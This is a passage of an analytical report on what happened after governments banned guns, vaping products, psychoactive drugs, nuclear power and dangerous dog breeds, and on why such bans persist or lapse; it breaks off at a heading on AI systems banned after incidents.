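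Bradley Bartos and colleagues used data from 28 other countries to estimate Australia's expected homicide rate after 1996. They found that the actual rate was about 25% lower, although the gap was widest from 2002, when Australia also restricted handguns. A change in how officials coded deaths made homicides look unusually low in the three years before 2006, which could account for some of the gap.

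McPhedran found a clearer result for women. The rate of women killed in gun homicides was about 39% below its earlier trend, while the rate for men was close to its earlier trend. If the agreement caused the difference for women, its rule against licensing people under domestic violence orders is at least as plausible an explanation as its ban on semi-automatics.

### The guns that came back

Australians later bought more guns of the kinds that remained legal. The number of registered guns fell from 3.2 million in 1996 to 2.2 million in 2001, but returned to 3.2 million by 2017. The population had grown, but the share of people with a licence had almost halved, so fewer owners held more guns each.

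In December 2025, gunmen used legally obtained weapons to attack a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. In response, the government of New South Wales limited each person to four guns. The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that owners can get up to A$1,000 for each gun over the limit.

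Australian owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month of the buyback, November 2026, and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined the national scheme. The other states and territories have set up their own schemes or refused to. It is much too early to look for an effect on deaths.

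### Britain and New Zealand

In March 1996, Thomas Hamilton killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, with guns he owned legally. Parliament responded by banning most handguns in early 1997, and extended the ban to small-calibre ones later that year. Owners handed in about 160,000 handguns.

Recorded handgun crime in England and Wales roughly doubled over the next four years, though changes in police recording inflated crime figures in that period. Opponents cite the increase as proof that the ban failed, but the ban could directly affect only shootings with guns that had been lawfully held, and criminals probably already got most of their handguns illegally.

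Mass shootings were also rare before the ban. In the decade before Dunblane, Britain had one comparable massacre, at Hungerford in 1987. The next after Dunblane was in Cumbria in 2010, when a licensed owner killed 12 people with a shotgun and a rifle that were still legal. A gap of 14 years between such rare events could easily be due to chance.

New Zealand's Parliament acted even faster after the Christchurch attack, taking less than four weeks to ban most semi-automatic guns and the parts needed to convert others. By the end of 2019, owners had handed in more than 56,000 guns. The ban was aimed at the deadliest kind of attack and did not cover most of the well over a million guns that New Zealanders own. The country had a single mass shooting in the 22 years before the ban, so it could take decades of records to show whether the risk has fallen.

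### The American evidence

American states have passed different gun laws at different times, which gives researchers the comparison groups that Australia lacks. RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of research on these laws in January. It covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition.

RAND rates the evidence on how bans on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines affect homicide as "inconclusive". NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites this rating as a sign that the bans do not control crime. But an inconclusive rating supports that claim no more than it supports the claim that the bans work. An earlier edition of RAND's review, summarised in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), found limited evidence that magazine bans may reduce mass shootings and deaths in them.

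The new edition found stronger evidence than before that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. This agrees with Australia's record, where the evidence that the ban worked is strongest for mass shootings and weakest for ordinary murder. Most murderers do not need a semi-automatic rifle, so banning those rifles makes little difference to them.

### What the successful bans had in common

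The bans that seem most likely to have worked covered physical objects that officials could identify. The magnet and dart bans also used the feature that caused the injuries as the legal test. A laboratory can measure a magnet's flux index, and anyone can see whether a dart has a spike. British police, by contrast, have to decide whether a dog has enough of the features of an XL Bully, and those features do not themselves cause injuries.

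It also helped that the agencies could reach the suppliers. CPSC sued two lawn dart retailers, and one of them, Sears, agreed to stop selling the darts in all its American shops months before the ban. When the first magnet rule came in, the agency could still pursue some identifiable companies. Under the second, it has to deal with anonymous online sellers, so the results should help show how much being able to reach suppliers matters. If emergency visits have not fallen since 2022, online enforcement is the first thing to examine.

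Users of hazardous products such as lawn darts and magnetic desk toys lost little from the bans, and they had harmless alternatives. Graham mentioned the "numerous alternatives" to lawn darts when the agency made its final decision on them (CPSC). People who like magnetic desk toys can buy weaker magnets. Gun owners lost more. Australia reduced their losses with exemptions and compensation, while British pistol shooters lost most of their sport.

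Removing products people already own seems to matter most when those products are durable. A lawn dart can still kill after a decade in a garage, and a rifle lasts far longer, so the Australian buyback served a safety purpose as well as compensating owners. But magnet injuries fell by nearly half without a general buyback, perhaps because families lose or throw away old sets, or because children mostly swallow magnets from new ones.

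These conditions come from a handful of bans, chosen partly for their good reputations. Nobody has tested the conditions against a full list of failed bans. The magnet figures are the only ones here that show harm falling under a restriction and rising again without it, but they count emergency visits because there were too few deaths to compare.

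## Where the harm goes when a category is banned

When a ban takes away people's usual source of nicotine, stimulants or electricity, they generally want a replacement, which can be harmful too. Lawn darts were an exception, because families who could no longer buy them did not look for a similar toy.

### Four kinds of displacement

Users may switch to a legal substitute, as when vapers go back to cigarettes or people who lose one AI model open another. Illegal sellers may take over from shops, so that the product stays much the same but nobody checks what is in it. An activity may move abroad, as when Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors. Or makers may redesign a product to fall just outside the legal definition.

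The right remedy depends on where the harm went. A government can make a safer substitute easy to get, send police after illegal sellers, seek agreements with other countries, or write a broader definition. Officials can't tell which to try if they know only that people are still getting hurt.

### When a substitute cancels the benefit

Suppose the banned thing causes *h* deaths per million uses. After the ban, a share *s* of those uses moves to a substitute that causes *k* deaths per million, and the other uses stop. For every million uses it ends, the ban saves this many lives:

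*h* − *s·k*

With *h* at 10, *s* at 0.6 and *k* at 8, the ban saves 10 − 4.8, or 5.2. The substitute is nearly as deadly as the original, but the ban still helps because 40% of the uses stop altogether. It causes more deaths than it prevents once *k* exceeds *h*/*s*, which here is 16.7. A ban can therefore save lives even when the substitute is more dangerous than the banned thing, provided enough people stop instead of switching. If everybody switches, *s* is 1, and any deadlier substitute makes the ban harmful. The earlier calculations about dogs assumed *s* was 1, since they gave every owner a replacement dog.

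The same formula covers illegal supply, because the street version of a drug is also a substitute. Suppose that 60% of uses move to the legal substitute as before, 20% continue with an illegal version that causes 15 deaths per million, and 20% stop. The saving shrinks to 10 − 4.8 − 3 = 2.2 deaths per million.

The result also depends on whose deaths a government counts. If a dangerous factory moves abroad, *k* may be zero for the country that banned it while the total number of deaths stays the same.

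### Vaping bans and cigarettes

In the summer of 2019, Americans who vaped began arriving in hospital with severe lung injuries. Cases peaked in September. By the following February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 2,807 people who had gone to hospital or died, including 68 who died (*Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping*, 2020).

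Investigators strongly suspected vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis liquids. They found it in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of 99 healthy people. Among roughly 2,000 patients whose habits were known, 82% had vaped products containing THC, the chemical in cannabis that produces a high. Of those who said where they got these products, 78% had used only informal sources such as friends and dealers. But CDC could not rule out other chemicals, and 14% of patients reported vaping only nicotine, though some of them may have been unwilling to admit using an illegal drug.

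State governments acted while this work was still going on. On 24 September the governor of Massachusetts, Charlie Baker, announced a four-month ban on all vaping products. KFF Health News reported that it covered nicotine and THC products, flavoured or not, in shops and online. Several other states temporarily banned flavoured nicotine products, which also addressed a separate concern about teenage vaping. None of these bans could do much about dealers, who were already breaking the law. Massachusetts lifted its emergency ban on 11 December, after its legislature had passed a permanent law against flavoured tobacco products (Public Health Law Center, 2020).

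The Massachusetts ban did stop shops from selling e-cigarettes. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* (Ali and colleagues) used checkout records to compare the state with others that had no ban. Sales fell 94% under the full ban and were 89% lower over the next year, when only flavoured products were banned. Checkout records tend to miss vape shops and websites, so the true fall was probably smaller.

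Some of those customers seem to have bought cigarettes instead. *The Impact of Banning Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems on Combustible Cigarette Sales* (2022) used trends in states without bans to estimate that cigarette sales in Massachusetts were 7.5% higher than they would have been without the full ban. It found no significant change in cigarette sales in states that had announced bans and then halted them. This is a useful check because those states had the same frightening news and a similar political reaction.

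The researchers worked for JUUL, then a leading vape maker, which had an interest in the result. But *The EVALI Outbreak and US Tobacco Sales* (Liber, Cahn and colleagues, 2022), funded by the Truth Initiative, an anti-tobacco organisation, also found a rise in Massachusetts. Its model implies an increase of about 4% overall and about 8% for the brands most popular with smokers under 21.

The studies disagree about whether flavour bans increased cigarette sales. The JUUL team estimated that sales rose 8.7% in Washington state and 1.0% in Rhode Island, though only the Washington figure was statistically significant. Liber and colleagues found no increase under partial bans. *Effect of Massachusetts House Bill No. 4196 on electronic cigarette use* found no change in cigarette sales in the Boston area, even after the temporary full ban on vapes. But its sales region included parts of Rhode Island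 and New Hampshire, where people could still buy at least some vapes, so any effect would have been harder to see.

*The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* (Cadham, Liber and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies and rated the evidence that restrictions increase cigarette sales as low quality. In one widely discussed result, high-school students in San Francisco had about twice the odds of recent smoking after a flavour ban, relative to other districts. Critics objected that the survey took place before the city enforced its ban. The review also found that between 6% and 39% of shops kept selling restricted flavours.

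Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, linked sales from 2018 to early 2023 to restrictions in seven states and more than 385 localities. For each standard 0.7 mL vape pod that shops did not sell because of a restriction, customers bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes.

By this formula, a flavour ban reduces harm in the short run only if one pod is worse than 11 to 15 cigarettes, which is very unlikely, because burning tobacco produces most of the poisons that kill smokers. But if flavours draw in teenagers who would never otherwise have used nicotine, a ban might prevent decades of addiction that would not appear in five years of sales data.

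The American rules also left room for redesign. In November 2018, under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), JUUL took most of its flavours out of shops but kept mint and menthol. The Cancer Letter's *ACS study* reports that JUUL's sales recovered within weeks and then exceeded their earlier level. In February 2020 the FDA acted against flavoured cartridges other than tobacco and menthol. The policy did not cover disposable vapes, and many teenagers soon moved to flavoured ones. ASTHO's *E-CIGARETTE POLICY OPTIONS FOR STATES*, a briefing from the association of state health officials, pointed out that states could restrict disposables separately.

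A much narrower rule, against putting vitamin E acetate in anything people inhale, would have targeted the cause of the 2019 illness. CDC recommended this and listed the additive's removal from some products among the likely reasons cases declined, along with public warnings and police action against illicit products.

### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

When the government banned a drug, British drug makers had long responded by altering the molecule slightly and selling the new version as a "legal high", often through "head shops", which sold drug paraphernalia. Parliament tried to end this with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defined the banned category by its effect. From 26 May 2016, the Act made it illegal to make or supply, for human consumption, any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol and caffeine. Possessing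 the drugs for personal use remained legal except in prisons and other places of detention.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) is the fullest account of what followed the ban. The department was reviewing its own policy, but it published unfavourable figures as well as favourable ones. Police identified 31 head shops that had closed and 332 that had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites, 68 closed or stopped selling them, and 17 said they had moved to other countries in the European Union. The National Crime Agency suspended another seven. It could not act against the remaining 12, only three of which were still active by August 2017.

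Street dealers took over part of the trade. In Manchester they appeared almost immediately, often close to the old head shops, selling synthetic cannabinoids (laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis). In north-east England, sellers worked from car boots and sent vulnerable young users on deliveries, paying them in drugs. The reviewers call it "leakage" when people outside a law's target benefit from it, as these less visible sellers did.

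Prices rose and use fell. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year dropped from 0.7% to 0.4%, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. The reviewers doubted that people had merely become less willing to admit it, because the fall came among people who still admitted taking other illegal drugs. This is decent evidence that the Act reduced use, though the survey covers only households, so it misses most homeless people and all prisoners.

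Deaths are harder to interpret. The review counted those involving substances that the Act covered when it began:

| Year, May to April | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 4 | 3 |
| 2013–14 | 6 | 22 |
| 2014–15 | 22 | 46 |
| 2015–16 | 42 | 125 |
| 2016–17 (after the Act) | 30 | 304 |

Neither the 29% fall in deaths in England and Wales nor the 143% rise in Scotland is strong evidence for or against the Act. The numbers for England and Wales are so small that a drop of 12 could be chance. In Scotland, deaths were already more than doubling every year before the Act, and they kept rising at a similar rate afterwards. Most of the increase involved etizolam, a sedative, usually alongside heroin or methadone. The Act did not stop the Scottish deaths, but there is no sign in the table that it caused them.

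Other official figures look better for the Act. The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* cites a fall from 123 deaths in 2016 to 61 in 2017. But the usual official category includes drugs such as mephedrone that were illegal long before the Act, and it counts deaths by the date they were registered.

The Act clearly failed in prisons. The number of adults in treatment for these drugs in prisons and other secure settings in England rose by a third in a year, from 3,609 to 4,816, while new cases among adults outside fell by 29%. Critics writing in The Conversation had predicted that use would shift towards prisoners and homeless people. But the drugs were already common in prisons before the Act, so it may have failed to solve that problem rather than created it.

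New substances also kept appearing in Britain, where government laboratories identified eight in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a group that campaigns for drugs to be legally regulated, presents this as proof that the cat-and-mouse game continued. But chemists still had reasons to redesign drugs, even though the new versions were illegal in Britain too. They sold to other countries, and British penalties were harsher under the older drug laws than under the ban. When the market is global, closing a gap in one country's definition removes only part of the incentive to redesign.

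### Germany after Fukushima

When a reactor shuts down and coal plants replace its output, the households it supplied hardly notice, because their electricity is the same. But people who live near the coal plants breathe more polluted air.

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors straight after the Fukushima disaster and set a timetable for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) asked how power plants would have run if those reactors had stayed open. A before-and-after comparison would not show this, because demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar supply were also changing.

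Jarvis and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from individual power plants to predict how each plant's output responded to conditions such as demand and fuel cost. They then used the model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the nuclear plants had stayed open, and attributed the gap between that estimate and actual output to the closures. They calculated how much pollution the extra fossil fuel burning added and used existing research on pollution and mortality to estimate the deaths.

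Coal plants and net imports of electricity filled most of the gap. The working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Together these figures value each death at roughly $7.6 million, and a lower value would reduce the total.

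In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the first estimate. They still concluded that the closures cost more than they saved unless policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

A rough check supports them. Bizet and Lévêque's most pessimistic figures give each reactor a one in 10,000 chance per year of a release costing €180 billion. For eight reactors, that is an expected loss of €144 million a year, about a twentieth of €3 billion, the lowest estimate of the closures' yearly cost. For the expected loss to match that cost, the yearly chance at each reactor would have to be about one in 480. That is three times the historical rate of core meltdowns, and most meltdowns have done far less damage than Fukushima. If the chance is one in 10,000, an accident would have to cost about €3.75 trillion,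 roughly a year of Germany's national output. Someone who thinks a reactor accident could be that bad can still defend the closures.

Defenders of the phase-out more often point out that renewables eventually replaced nuclear power. By 2023, renewable generation had grown since 2010 by more than Germany's reactors produced in 2010, and coal generation was about half its 2011 level. But Germany could have burned even less coal if it had built the same wind and solar farms and also kept its reactors. Their argument works only if the phase-out caused some of that building, for instance by making investors confident that nuclear plants would not undercut them. This is possible, but a model that takes the growth of renewables as given cannot test it.

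The estimated harm also depends on what would have happened without Fukushima. A 2002 law had already set Germany on course to close its reactors by about the early 2020s, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only months before the disaster. If a later government would have cancelled the extension anyway, the disaster brought closures forward by a few years, and some of the later deaths should be attributed to the 2002 law.

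### Japan after Fukushima

Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Reactors then stopped one by one for inspection, and political opposition and new safety rules kept them from restarting. By May 2012 all of them were off. This was closer to a long suspension than a ban, and restarts under the new rules began in 2015.

Japan's utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal, which was expensive and raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studies how the higher prices affected people's health. Some regions had depended heavily on reactors and others hardly at all, so price increases varied widely, reaching 38% in one region. The economists compared regions to estimate how much less electricity people used as prices rose, and whether cold weather killed more people where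 prices had risen most.

"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" attributes about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. That estimate covers 21 large cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was affected in the same way, the national figure would be around 4,500. For comparison, the paper cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the Fukushima plant and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

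Many of these people died because they used less heating, not because they switched to something worse. The formula above treats everyone who stops using the banned thing as safe, which is reasonable for lawn darts but badly wrong for electricity in winter. When the banned thing protects people, the formula should also include the harm to users who go without it.

Neidell and colleagues compare those deaths with the accident's toll. But closing reactors could only prevent another accident, so the fairer comparison is with the deaths a second one might have caused, multiplied by its chance of happening. About 50 reactors running for four years make 200 reactor-years. At the historical rate of one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of another was about 13%. If it had killed as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown prevented about 180 deaths on average and caused an estimated 4,500.

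Supporters of the shutdown can fairly answer that the historical rate understates the risk Japan faced in 2011, because nobody yet knew which other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses, and an accident closer to Tokyo could have been far worse. But the risk would have to be 25 times higher to close the gap, which is a reason to inspect the most exposed plants first rather than keep every plant shut for years.

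The estimate of deaths may attribute too much to prices, because the government was also urging people to save electricity and the earthquake had hurt some regions more than others. But the estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would raise it. A subsidy for winter heating might have prevented many of the deaths even if no reactors had restarted.

### Where displacement was small

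Displacement does not always cancel out the effect of a ban. After Britain's Act, most online sellers stopped selling the drugs. Of 41 British websites that researchers followed, 27 closed, nine removed the drugs, and four moved to European servers and stopped selling to British customers. The Home Office found too little evidence to say that adults in general had switched to other drugs, though some homeless and other vulnerable users had.

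Vaping restrictions show a similar split. *Comprehensive E-Cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use Among Youth and Adults* found that statewide flavour bans led young adults to vape less and smoke more, but did not change either habit among adults aged 25 and over. A ban can also fail without moving people to a substitute. Nitrous oxide came under the 2016 Act, but the share of adults using it barely changed, from 2.3% in 2013/14 to 2.4% in 2016/17.

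Habit and need probably explain much of the difference. In 2017/18, 59% of Britons who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year had taken it only once or twice, and such people can stop fairly easily. Dependent users in hostels and prisons could not stop so easily, and they were also the most likely to die. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of a ban in such cases, because *h* is an average over all uses, and the uses that a ban ends most easily tend to be the least dangerous.

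## How long bans last after the incident

Repealing a ban is hard, even when it pushes people towards something worse or the danger behind it has passed. Repeal is politically risky, and a ban tends to remove the people who could argue against it and the evidence they would use.

### Why a ban can outlast its reasons

Lifting a ban can hurt a politician even if it doesn't endanger the public. Suppose that legalizing a banned type of dog would leave the total number of deaths unchanged, because owners had already replaced the banned dogs with others just as dangerous. If the newly legal type killed someone once every two years on average, the chance of at least one such death during a five-year parliament would be 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. The minister who lifted the ban would almost certainly have to answer for that death, and nobody could identify the people whom other dogs would have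 killed if the ban had stayed.

A ban can also wipe out the industry that would campaign to end it. Companies close, engineers retire, and universities stop training new ones, so a country that lifts the ban decades later needs new inspectors and operators. A short suspension avoids most of this, as when Italy let ChatGPT back in 2023 after about a month.

A ban also stops evidence of safe use from accumulating. In the earlier example of a new technology, one accident raised the estimated rate to 1.5/60, or 0.025 a year. Another 60 years of operation without an accident would halve it to 1.5/120, and 60 plants could complete those years of operation in one calendar year. Under a complete ban, the estimate stays at 0.025. Other countries' experience can provide the missing evidence, but supporters of the ban can reply that conditions there are different.

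### What close votes reveal

Klonick's warning that a bad rule is hard to replace is plausible, but a few notorious examples cannot show how often this happens. The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff studied the question more broadly, using American state referendums. His abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes data on more than 800 state policies that went to close votes since 1900.

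He compared proposals that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A proposal with 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one with 49.5%, so whether it passes is close to luck. If the two groups differ decades later, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, mostly because supporters got the failed policies through in the first few decades after the vote. Winning the first vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being law a century later by about 40 percentage points. About half of the surviving policies would have existed even if they had lost that vote, so a law's age overstates how much its first vote mattered.

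Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention. He found no sign that voters came to like a policy because they had lived with it. Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted about as long as the rest, so policies don't survive because of triviality alone.

Unlike the policies in his sample, bans that follow disasters often pass easily. His simulations suggest that the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because those would probably have become law eventually. Policies that attract more public interest after the vote also persist less. He has too few cases on any one subject to say whether safety bans follow the general pattern. His evidence on Congress suggests that proposals that fail there often pass later in a weaker form. He also counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in force,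 so a policy can count as surviving even after it has changed a great deal.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act since 1991

By that measure the Dangerous Dogs Act has lasted, though Parliament has changed it repeatedly. At first, courts that convicted an owner had to order the destruction of an unregistered pit bull, a registered one found in public without a muzzle or lead, or a dog of any breed that had injured someone while dangerously out of control. The rule applied even in a case where the owner had taken the muzzle off because the dog was choking.

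Lord Houghton of Sowerby, a peer who had opposed the Act from the start, introduced a Bill that kept the ban but let courts spare a dog. A Lords committee backed it unanimously, but the government refused to support it in March 1996. The minister, Lord Courtown, accepted that owners might still be deterred in some cases, but he told peers that people would inevitably think the Act "had been weakened" and might then ignore its other rules (Hansard (1996)). The committee had pointed out that the number of registered pit bulls had already fallen from 8,600 to 3,600, and that all of them were neutered.

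When peers tried for the fourth time to soften the penalty that December, Lord Soulsby said that 85% of the public had supported the Act in 1991 and 85% now wanted it amended or repealed. He gave no source for either figure, and he opposed repeal himself. Baroness Mallalieu, who also supported the Bill, agreed that much of the Act had worked well (Hansard, 1996). The government still refused, although even the law's leading critics in the Lords were asking only for a gentler penalty.

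Ministers gave way three months later, after the Home Affairs Committee of the House of Commons proposed a compromise (Hansard (1997)). Under the UK Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* (1997), a court must still order a dog's destruction unless satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public. The owner of a dog born before the 1991 deadline also needs a good reason for not registering it. Ministers probably found the change easier to accept because destruction remained the default, which let them still call the law tough.

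The list of banned types has only grown. Judges went on criticising the Act, and one court in 2008 called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute", according to the legal article *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025). But although a minister can add a type by order, removing the pit bull would take new legislation because the Act itself names it. When ministers added the XL Bully in 2023, they used a second order to set up compensation and exemptions, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Dangerous Dogs (Compensation and Exemption Schemes)* (2023) from Defra, the environment department.

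The exemption rules changed again in 2026, also by order. Since 1 November, owners have had to ensure that an adult supervises any child under 12 who is close to a banned dog at home, a situation the muzzle rule didn't cover. The government also dropped compulsory insurance from 1 July because the only available insurer had withdrawn, according to its press release *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026). Owners remain liable for injuries, but some will be unable to pay for them.

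According to the government's guidance *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, owners who no longer think their dog is an XL Bully can now ask Defra to withdraw the dog's certificate. Anyone who missed the registration deadline needs a court order to keep their dog. So officials have corrected details of the ban for 35 years without reconsidering whether to ban types of dog at all. In March 2026 the UK government again called the law an important part of protecting the public.

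### Italy's long exit from nuclear power

In Italy, a second disaster renewed a ban on nuclear power just as the government was trying to end it. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted in a referendum on nuclear power. The three questions covered narrower issues than whether to close the reactors, such as the state's power to choose sites over local objections. But governments took the result as a rejection of the technology, and the last reactors closed in 1990.

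Silvio Berlusconi's government began preparing to build new nuclear plants in 2009. Opponents secured another referendum, and the Fukushima disaster happened three months before the vote. In June 2011 about 94% of voters rejected the plan, with turnout of about 55%. The accident was weak evidence about the new designs the government wanted to build.

Parliament has now tried again, with a new nuclear law that the Chamber of Deputies approved in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86 and the Senate passed on 23 September by 81 to 51 (Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026)). Most of the work is still to come, because the law authorises no reactors and the government has 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, nevertheless said the vote completed a process that had begun three years earlier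 (World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026)).

New energy needs and a new majority put nuclear power back on Italy's agenda. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Giorgia Meloni's government cites rising demand for electricity, climate targets, and the energy shortages exposed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a June 2026 poll, about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. This fits Freitas-Groff's account of fading attention, although attention returned quickly in 2011.

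Lifting the ban will not restore what Italy lost. The country still has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors. The small reactors the government favours would cost an estimated €3 billion to €6 billion for 300 megawatts, before grid connections. Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, expects the new rules to show that private investors have little interest in building them. If he is right, Italy could end its ban and still have no reactors, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the price.

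### The American ban that expired

The US assault weapons ban of 1994 expired after ten years under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The campaign for the ban had grown after mass shootings, including one in 1989 in which a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California.

The law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. It named some models and covered others if they had at least two listed features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount, so makers could remove a feature and sell much the same rifle. People could keep and resell guns and magazines made before the ban.

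The criminologist Christopher Koper assessed the ban's results for the Justice Department's research institute in 2004. Across the cities he studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by between 17% and 72%. But criminals had used these weapons in only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban. Even if no criminal switched to another gun, multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a reduction in gun crime of between 0.3% and 5.8%. Koper expected that if the ban were renewed, any effect on gun violence would be small, perhaps too small to measure. He also warned that the full effect might take years to appear, because Americans still owned millions of the older magazines.

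Mass shootings are a better test, because attackers who want to kill many people gain more from large magazines. In 2019 Charles DiMaggio and colleagues found that the rate of deaths in mass shootings was about 70% lower during the ban than in the other years from 1981 to 2017. But they counted only 44 shootings, so a few very deadly ones strongly affected the result, and they had no comparison group because the ban was national. RAND reasonably rates the evidence as inconclusive, though the figures are more encouraging than those for ordinary gun crime.

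The ban lapsed on 13 September 2004 because Congress had not extended it, which had little to do with any of these studies. In March the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but the bill's supporters then withdrew their support and it failed by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on an extension, though President George W. Bush had said he would sign one. Without the sunset clause, the ban's opponents would have had to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president, which they probably could not have done.

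Since then, the lack of a ban has lasted just as stubbornly. The Senate rejected a new ban by 60 votes to 40 in 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The House passed one by 217 to 213 in 2022, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Thalidomide's controlled return

Doctors found a use for thalidomide after its makers withdrew it. The German company Grünenthal launched it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. Makers withdrew it in West Germany and Britain in late 1961. The United States had never approved it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to accept the applicant's evidence that it was safe.

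In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep because of a painful complication of the disease. The patient's sores began to heal within days. Sheskin could discover this only because some thalidomide was still available. Researchers then tested it on other patients, and in 1998 the United States approved it for that complication.

The approval came with unusually strict conditions. Doctors, pharmacists and patients all had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacists could supply no more than four weeks' treatment at a time. These rules addressed the way the drug causes harm, so patients could benefit from it even though it was still dangerous. In 2006 the regulator also approved the drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

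Thalidomide did more harm in South America, where access was looser. In 1996 Eduardo Castilla and colleagues reported 34 children born there with thalidomide injuries after 1965, mostly in areas with leprosy. These cases show that the drug was still dangerous. But many more people needed it for leprosy there than in the United States, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the American controls.

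### American cities that let pit bulls back

Local dog bans are easier to reverse than a national exit from nuclear power. Pit bulls remain legal in the next town, so owners can still campaign for them and people can compare results in neighbouring places. Even so, Denver's ban lasted from 1989 until the end of 2020. The city council voted to replace it with permits in February 2020, but Mayor Michael Hancock vetoed the change because he thought it would increase the risk to the public. The council fell one vote short of overriding him. Voters approved the permits that November by nearly two to one. Under the permit system, an owner who goes three years without a violation can switch to an ordinary dog licence.

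A referendum spares politicians much of the blame for repealing a ban, but voters sometimes keep the ban. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, 63% voted in 2012 to keep a pit bull ban that also dated from 1989. It ended only in 2023, when the state legislature barred local governments from banning dogs by breed. The legislators who overruled the county's voters answered to a much larger electorate.

Evidence about injuries had more influence in the Netherlands, where the government announced in 2008 that it would lift its pit bull ban because the ban had not reduced bites. The studies of dog laws show that bites are a poor measure of deaths and maulings, so this decision too may have been based on the wrong measure.

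### When a ban should last

It is good for a ban to last if the danger does. Lawn darts are as dangerous now as they were in 1988, when the United States banned them, and people have other garden games, so Congress would gain little by reconsidering the ban every ten years. The thalidomide disaster led Congress in 1962 to require companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. That rule has lasted for more than 60 years, and patients are better off for it.

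Sunset clauses are most useful when the evidence is weak at the start and likely to improve. The expiry date has to give the ban enough time to work. Ten years was short for the assault weapons ban, because magazines made before it were durable and still legal. The XL Bully ban will take years to have its full effect. An expiry date can also encourage suppliers to hold their stock until the ban ends.

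Legislators could instead require a review by a set date and leave the law in force unless they vote to change it. That would keep a useful ban from lapsing through an accident of Senate procedure, but it would also let ministers ignore an unwelcome finding, as the British government did with the Lords committee in 1996. The choice depends on whether letting a good ban lapse would do more harm than keeping a bad one that nobody wants the blame for ending.

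## AI systems that governments switched off or banned after an incident

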